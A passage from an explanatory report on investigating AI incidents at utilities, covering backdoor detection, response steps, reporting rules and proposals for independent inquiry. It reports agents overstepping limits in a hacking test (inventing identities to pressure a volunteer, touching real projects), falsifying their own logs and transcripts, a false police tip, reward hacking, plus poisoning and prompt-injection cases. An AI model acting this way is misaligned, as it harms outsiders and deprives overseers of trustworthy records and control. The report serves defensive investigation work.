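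A valid signature from the developer is the best evidence that a model has not been swapped. Unlike a scan, a signature check works regardless of what the change does. It relies on the same assumption as the first of Goldwasser's results, that signatures are hard to forge. But like a match with a saved copy, a valid signature does not show that the model was clean to begin with, and anyone who steals the developer's key can sign a tampered model.

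If the developer saved and signed a copy of the model every week during training, investigators can look for the first copy with the harmful behavior and examine what went into it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a stronger safeguard, which is for the developer to prove mathematically that it correctly followed an agreed training procedure. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data. Producing it would take considerably more computing than the training itself, and the method works poorly if the customer relies on the developer to choose the procedure.

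An attacker who uses a backdoor has to include the trigger in the model's input. If the operator saved the inputs as well as the AI's commands, the plant's records may contain the trigger, even if no one could have found it beforehand. The input alone would not prove that the model had a backdoor, since researchers have found that classifiers without backdoors also make errors when someone changes an input slightly. Investigators could compare the input with independent measurements to see whether anyone had changed it.

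If the model runs on the developer's servers, the operator may have neither the model file nor a complete record of what the model received. It would have to ask the developer for them, and the developer's product is under suspicion. The operator can reduce this dependence by keeping its own copy of everything it sends to the model and gets back.

### Who put the behavior there?

Suppose the tests show that the AI at the waterworks doubles the dose whenever one sensor reads exactly zero. This could be a backdoor, or the AI could have learned it from an ordinary week of records in which the sensor was out of service and staff happened to be dosing heavily by hand.

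An attacker with access to the training data could have added the same records. Training on them would produce the same kind of model, so no test of the model alone could show whether the records were genuine. Any such test has a likelihood ratio of 1, as with an undetectable backdoor, although here the harmful behavior is observable.

Reese and colleagues call accidental weaknesses of this kind "natural trojans." For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them. Such shortcuts caused false alarms in the program's detectors, and an outsider can exploit them much as they would a planted backdoor. An incident can therefore involve both an accidental training flaw and a deliberate attack.

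Other detectors have the same difficulty. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues detected planted backdoors, but it also detected political censorship in Chinese models and a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Microsoft notes that benign failures in a model's development can produce behavior that looks like a backdoor. Some of the false alarms in the study by Egler and colleagues were partly justified, because harmless training had unintentionally weakened the model's safeguards. For instance, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

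Investigators can sometimes distinguish tampering from accidental misbehavior by comparing versions of the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave 33 fine-tuned models and their originals the same text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and subtracted one model's internal activity from the other's. The difference often pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI investigator with this information and five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator with 50 questions but without the information.

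The comparison was much less successful at recovering details. The investigator gave a largely complete description of the training for 30% of the models, compared with 1% when using chat alone. The traces also faded when the training covered a broad range of subjects, as it does when a developer turns a raw model into a chatbot. *Diff Mining* instead compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to possible next words, including unlikely ones, so it may depend less on a single strong trace.

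Even a vague answer can help if it shows when the behavior appeared and which data to examine. At the waterworks, investigators could compare the suspicious week of training records with the operators' logbook and the chlorine supplier's deliveries. If all three show heavy dosing, the AI probably learned the behavior by accident. If the logbook shows a normal week and the training records came from an account nobody recognizes, poisoning is much more likely.

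An insider would be harder to identify. Reese and colleagues warn that people with legitimate access can more easily poison data or plant a trigger. An insider could add false records under their own name through the normal process. Investigators would then know who added the data, but would still have to establish whether that person knew it was false.

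## How the diagnosis changes response and reporting

Investigators may need weeks to find out whether someone tampered with a model, but an operator whose AI has just doubled the chlorine dose has to act within minutes. Some of the first steps are the same whatever the cause, while others, such as restoring a backup or warning other plants, depend on the diagnosis. The law may also require a report before there is a diagnosis.

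### What to do before anyone knows the cause

The first task is to make the process safe. CISA advises operators to build failsafe mechanisms that return an AI-controlled process to ordinary automation or manual control, and to decide in advance when to use them. It also says incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. A waterworks, for example, could return chlorine dosing to the old controller whenever the chlorine level exceeded a fixed limit, whether an accident or an attack had raised the dose.

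The fallback has to be independent of the part that went wrong. If the AI doubled the chlorine dose because of a false sensor reading, an ordinary controller using the same sensor will double it too. CISA therefore recommends training staff to check an AI's output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. A technician could also test the chlorine in a water sample by hand.

Staff must also be able to run the plant themselves. Ukrainian companies could restore power by hand in 2015 because they had practice, and CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose such skills. CISA also advises operators to keep control over when to disable a vendor's AI features. A utility that needs the vendor's help to turn the AI off may be slow to take even this first step.

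Stopping an AI agent can destroy evidence, because shutting it down may erase its working state, including material that would explain its action. AI Investigations, an open reference site for people who investigate AI incidents, recommends that responders first revoke the agent's credentials, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and only then shut it down. Without credentials, an AI that controls a water plant can no longer change the chlorine dose, but responders can still copy its working state. The advice comes from an early draft based on public accounts of incidents, and according to the site, no standard exists for preserving an agent's state. If revoking the credentials would take too long to protect the water supply, the operator has to cut the AI off and accept the loss of evidence.

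The same draft advises responders to wait before asking the agent why it acted. The answer may be unreliable, as Anthropic found when Mythos 5 gave different answers depending on the audience it was told to expect. The question also enters the agent's context, so it could change what the agent does next.

Restarting a computer destroys evidence too, but Salfati and Pease don't forbid it, because no rule can specify in advance when a quick repair is worth losing evidence. They also recommend sharing as little information as possible over outside networks that an attacker could monitor. The same caution would make sense if the suspected AI can read the staff's email.

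Some evidence will exist only if the operator arranged to record it beforehand. CISA advises logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and identifying the AI separately from people and other machines in those logs. If the AI shares an engineer's account, investigators may be unable to tell which of them changed the dose.

### What depends on the cause

Once the process is stable, the operator has to decide what to isolate, whether to restore a backup and whom to warn. CISA wants incident plans to cover both attacks on an AI and failures of an AI, but it doesn't compare the steps for each. Its advice and the incidents of 2026 suggest these differences:

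| Cause | What to isolate | Would a backup help? | Other sites at risk | Whom to tell first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | The failed part | Only with damaged software or settings | Sites with the same part | The equipment supplier |
| AI mistake | The AI's control of the process | Perhaps, if a recent update caused the mistake | Sites where the same model meets similar conditions | The AI's supplier |
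| AI misalignment | The AI's control, credentials and access to logs | Only if it holds an earlier model without the behavior | Potentially every site running the model | The model's developer |
| Compromise of the AI | The AI and the attacker's way in | Yes, if it predates the tampering and the way in is closed | Sites sharing the model, supplier or data source | Security authorities and the supplier |

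CISA recommends defining a known good state for the plant, so that operators can tell when to restore a backup. If someone has altered the model file, restoring an older copy may solve the problem. If the model is misaligned, restoring an older copy usually brings back the same behavior, because the model already behaved that way when the operator saved the copy. A backup doesn't help with model drift either, because the change is in the plant rather than the model.

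Prompt injection needs a different repair, because the model file is intact. If a hostile maintenance note caused the high dose, a freshly restored AI would read the note and might raise the dose again. The operator has to copy the note as evidence, remove it from the AI's inputs and find out how it got there.

A misaligned AI should be isolated from more systems than one that made a mistake. An AI that misjudged the incoming water has no reason to interfere with the investigation, but a misaligned one might, as OpenAI's agents did when they falsified parts of their own transcripts. If operators took away only its control of the chlorine pump, it could still alter the logs.

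The risk to other sites also depends on the diagnosis. Copies of a model are identical, so a flaw in one is in all of them, whereas a worn bearing usually reveals little about bearings elsewhere unless the manufacturer made a bad batch. Suppose 20 waterworks use the same AI, and on a night with unusual water each copy has a 2% chance of doubling the dose by mistake. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one site doubles the dose that night is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A backdoor triggered by something all 20 sites receive, such as a weather forecast, could affect them all at once.

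Switching off the AI at all 20 sites would be a poor response to one broken sensor, particularly if some sites no longer have enough staff to dose by hand. But if the model is misaligned or compromised, the other sites need to know quickly. CISA wants AI vendors to tell customers when they find signs that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Vendors would not have to determine first whether the cause was a mistake, misalignment or an attack. But the guidance is voluntary, so an operator that wants these warnings has to require them in its contract.

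CISA's list of AI risks includes manipulation, drift and unreliability, but not a model knowingly going against its instructions. An operator following the guidance would probably handle misalignment as an AI failure. That would work for the first hour, when the steps are the same for both, but less well later, because failure procedures don't normally include looking for accounts the system has created for itself.

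### Whether intent matters

In March 2018 a ski lift malfunctioned at the Gudauri resort in the republic of Georgia and injured 12 people. Officials blamed the equipment. That same day, researchers had found the lift vendor's control systems exposed on the internet, and a security specialist later asked whether the accident had been an attack. Joe Weiss, the control-system specialist whose blog had spread the Illinois pump story, replied that the answer didn't matter. He defends that view in Control Global's *Malfunction or cyber attack* (2019).

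Weiss argues that accidents and attacks often have the same impact, and that the operator may never learn which occurred. Controllers keep little forensic evidence, and a skilled attacker can imitate a malfunction, as Stuxnet's makers did. Weiss also cites a large power outage in Florida in 2008, which began with an engineer's actions in a substation. The engineer had not used the network, so there were no network traces to examine. Weiss writes that only the engineer's motive, "I'm mad" or "oops," would have distinguished an attack from an accident.

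Weiss wants a proper root-cause analysis by a team that includes engineers and network security staff. He considers intent irrelevant as long as the team can identify the malfunction and prevent it from happening again. An insurance company objected that the cause mattered to it, and Weiss accepts that insurers have a problem if nobody can tell a malfunction from an attack.

Intent matters again under that condition. If the Florida engineer had made a mistake, a clearer procedure or a device that blocks the dangerous action might prevent a repeat, but an angry engineer would look for another way to cause an outage. In two cases, people restored a system's function without removing the cause of the problem. Petro Rabigh restarted in June 2017 with the intruders still in its network. OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 with a rebuilt server, and its agents were back on the internet a day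 later.

Experts disagree about how likely a model is to misbehave again after a restart. One expert quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* blames the people who placed hacking agents in flawed or deliberately permissive tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI, points out that agents from several developers repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorized, which suggests to him that the behavior may be hard to eliminate.

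If the tests caused the misbehavior, an operator could restart the AI after restoring the missing restrictions. If Hobbhahn is right, the operator also needs limits that hold whatever the model does, such as a pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose. Such a pump would also protect against a typing error or an intruder's command. Weiss's argument is therefore strongest for protections like this and for the first hours of an incident, and weakest for deciding whether to reconnect the AI.

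### Two incidents, an hour and two months

In July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) contained the incident before it knew what had motivated the agents involved. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The institute had given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities.

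On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source software project. They ended every run of the test and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

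They reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models, only after that. In 10 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The worst agent had invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting its code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (about 21%) and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). These figures could help an institute decide which model to suspend first, but they are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

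The motive took longer to examine. In some runs the institute had set up the task incorrectly, so the agent believed it could not succeed without breaking the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where the intended solution was available. When the institute published its report, it could not say when the agents had understood that their actions were real. By then it had notified GitHub, where the software project was hosted, helped remove what the agents had left there, and contacted others affected, none of which required a diagnosis.

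The hour is less impressive when counted from the first unauthorized action, on July 25. A general monitoring tool that wasn't designed to watch the test raised the alarm, and the institute had not blocked the agents from contacting outsiders. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but that was partly because the project's maintainer refused the code and a member of the public opened a suspicious file in a secure environment.

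Another case that month took far longer to come to light. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." The tip had been marked as spam. A single web form submission may also be harder to notice than data flowing out through an anonymity network.

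The police needed to know that the tip was false, so that no detective would spend time on it, but they did not need to know whether Claude had made a mistake or was misaligned. Similarly, a waterworks can tell its customers how much chlorine is in the water long before it can explain the level.

### Reporting rules that ask about the cause

US power companies face some reporting rules that depend on how much harm an incident did and others that depend on why it happened. Under the grid security standard CIP-008, in the version that took effect in 2021, operators must report a serious cyber security incident within one hour of determining that it is one. The standard's definition of an incident covers malicious acts and suspicious events. The Department of Energy's form DOE-417 also covers cyber events, but some of its criteria concern only size, such as an uncontrolled loss of at least 300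 megawatts for 15 minutes or more. A utility would have to report such a loss even if it knew that a failed transformer had caused it.

The one-hour deadline doesn't start if the engineers conclude that nothing malicious happened. Weiss similarly objected in 2019 that security rules for power companies assume someone will identify an attack quickly. He cited a US electric utility where intruders went unnoticed for more than seven months.

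Operators of other US infrastructure are waiting for a general rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. The rule would require companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA missed Congress's deadline for finishing the rule and then missed its September target. The rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

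In the meantime, CISA has expanded its reporting form to include details from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' techniques. The expanded form suits a utility that has found an intruder but is less useful to one whose AI doubled a chemical dose for unknown reasons, since there may be no attacker to describe.

A utility may also have to report a single cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says officials have paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the new rule to existing ones (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Until the rules are aligned, the same event could count as a cyber incident for one agency but not for another.

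The European Union asks about the cause early but doesn't require certainty. Under Article 23 of its 2022 NIS2 Directive, which covers energy and water companies among others, companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and, where applicable, say whether they suspect an unlawful or malicious act. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report, including the likely root cause, about a month later. Under these rules, the water district in Illinois could have reported the Russian login as a suspected malicious act, then withdrawn the suspicion once the contractor explained his vacation.

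The EU's AI Act has its own duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI, which falls mainly on the AI's provider. AI Investigations lists the deadlines in Article 73 as 15 days in general, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for widespread incidents or those that disrupt critical infrastructure. The Act counts malfunctions as incidents, so the duty doesn't depend on malice. But the provider only has to report once it establishes a link between its AI and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If a waterworks blames a faulty sensor, the provider may see no reason to report.

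Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the AI in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This protects evidence from well-meant repairs like those at Petro Rabigh. AI Investigations points out that the Act requires an investigation but doesn't specify a method.

None of this applies to a waterworks' AI yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. AI Investigations gives the old starting date of August 2, 2026. The December 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Until then, European rules require a water company to mention suspected malice but don't generally require its AI's supplier to report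 a mistake or misalignment. The exception is developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whom the Act has required to report serious incidents since August 2025, whether or not they have signed the EU's code of practice.

### What falls between attack and malfunction

Future US guidance may divide incidents by cause in a similar way. Raunak and Cihon presented two categories at a NIST workshop in May 2026, and each would get its own guidance. For attacks on AI, such as prompt injection and poisoned data, NIST plans to update its advice on cybersecurity incidents. It also plans new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focused on harm to national security and public safety.

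The slides have no separate category for misalignment. They list "reward hacking," in which a model games the measure of its success, as a malfunction, alongside hallucinations and failures in critical infrastructure. This is correct in that no outsider attacked the AI. But Hugging Face had to respond to OpenAI's agents as it would to any break-in, and guidance on malfunctions would not cover that response.

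Prompt injection belongs in both categories. For example, an outsider could attack the AI at a waterworks by putting instructions in a maintenance note, and the AI could then harm customers by raising the chemical dose. Responders would need to remove the note and flush the pipes, but security staff who follow only the guidance on attacks might forget about the water already in the pipes, and engineers who follow only the guidance on malfunctions might leave the note in place.

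The slides' working definition of an attack includes any event that endangers an AI system or its stored information "without lawful authority," whether or not an outsider is involved. An agent that falsified its own logs might therefore count as both the attacker and the system under attack. Weiss quotes a broader definition of a cyber incident from NIST's glossary. It doesn't mention malice or authority, so he counts the ski lift accident as a cyber incident whatever caused it.

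Nobody knows the cause of most incidents on the first day, but the slides have no category for an unknown cause. AI Investigations argues that an investigation should determine the category, so it gives one set of first steps for all cases. NIST could still do something similar, since the slides only sketch the problem and include a question to the workshop about whether other guidance was needed.

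### Proposals for independent investigation

Developers usually have the best evidence about their models, but they also have the most to lose from publishing it. One proposal addresses this by setting out the evidence an investigation needs, and another by asking for outside investigators.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back through working conditions to the airline's management. It sorts the causes of AI incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. An AI at a waterworks might set a chemical dose too high partly because of faulty training data (a system factor), partly because of a misleading note (a contextual factor), and partly because it failed to notice that the note was out of date (a cognitive error). The developer could fix the training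 data, while the operator could control which notes the AI reads.

To test such explanations, investigators need logs of everything the agent read and did, documents on how the developer built and changed it, and information about its tools. In 2025, for example, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from Microsoft's public notices whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway, which would be closer to misalignment.

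They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer where incidents would be more severe. They note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and had agreed with some customers to keep nothing. If a utility took two months to notice a problem, as Anthropic did with the false tip, the developer could by then have no copy of the evidence.

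AI Investigations objects that the framework doesn't cover AI that pursues its own goals or show how to weigh competing explanations. The first objection is partly unfair, because Ezell and colleagues count performing an unwanted task, such as manipulating a user, as a cognitive error. But they treat these errors as flaws in an agent's visible behavior and make no claim about its state of mind. Investigators who want to tell misalignment from a mistake would still need experiments like Anthropic's reruns.

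METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, made its own proposal in July 2026, before that inquiry had finished. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

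Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive anyone and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the origin of the behavior in training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. METR says investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behavior disappears. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry.

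The inquiry at OpenAI was closer to the narrower kind, because the investigators could not run the main model or trace the behavior to its training. In September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI a letter that accused it of limiting independent accountability and asked whether it had restricted the information available to the investigators. The letter set a deadline of September 24 for the answers (Blumenthal, 2026).

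Outside investigators also depend on the developer's records being genuine. In October, METR called for developers to treat the tools that record AI behavior as security-critical infrastructure, because models were starting to cover up evidence. The same month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

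Neither proposal was written for power or water plants, where the evidence would be divided between two companies. The utility would have the valve positions and sensor readings, and the developer would have the model and perhaps its reasoning. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers prepare secure access to a model for investigators, on site or through a special connection, and grant it when an incident is severe enough. A utility could ask for this access in its contract before it lets the AI control anything.
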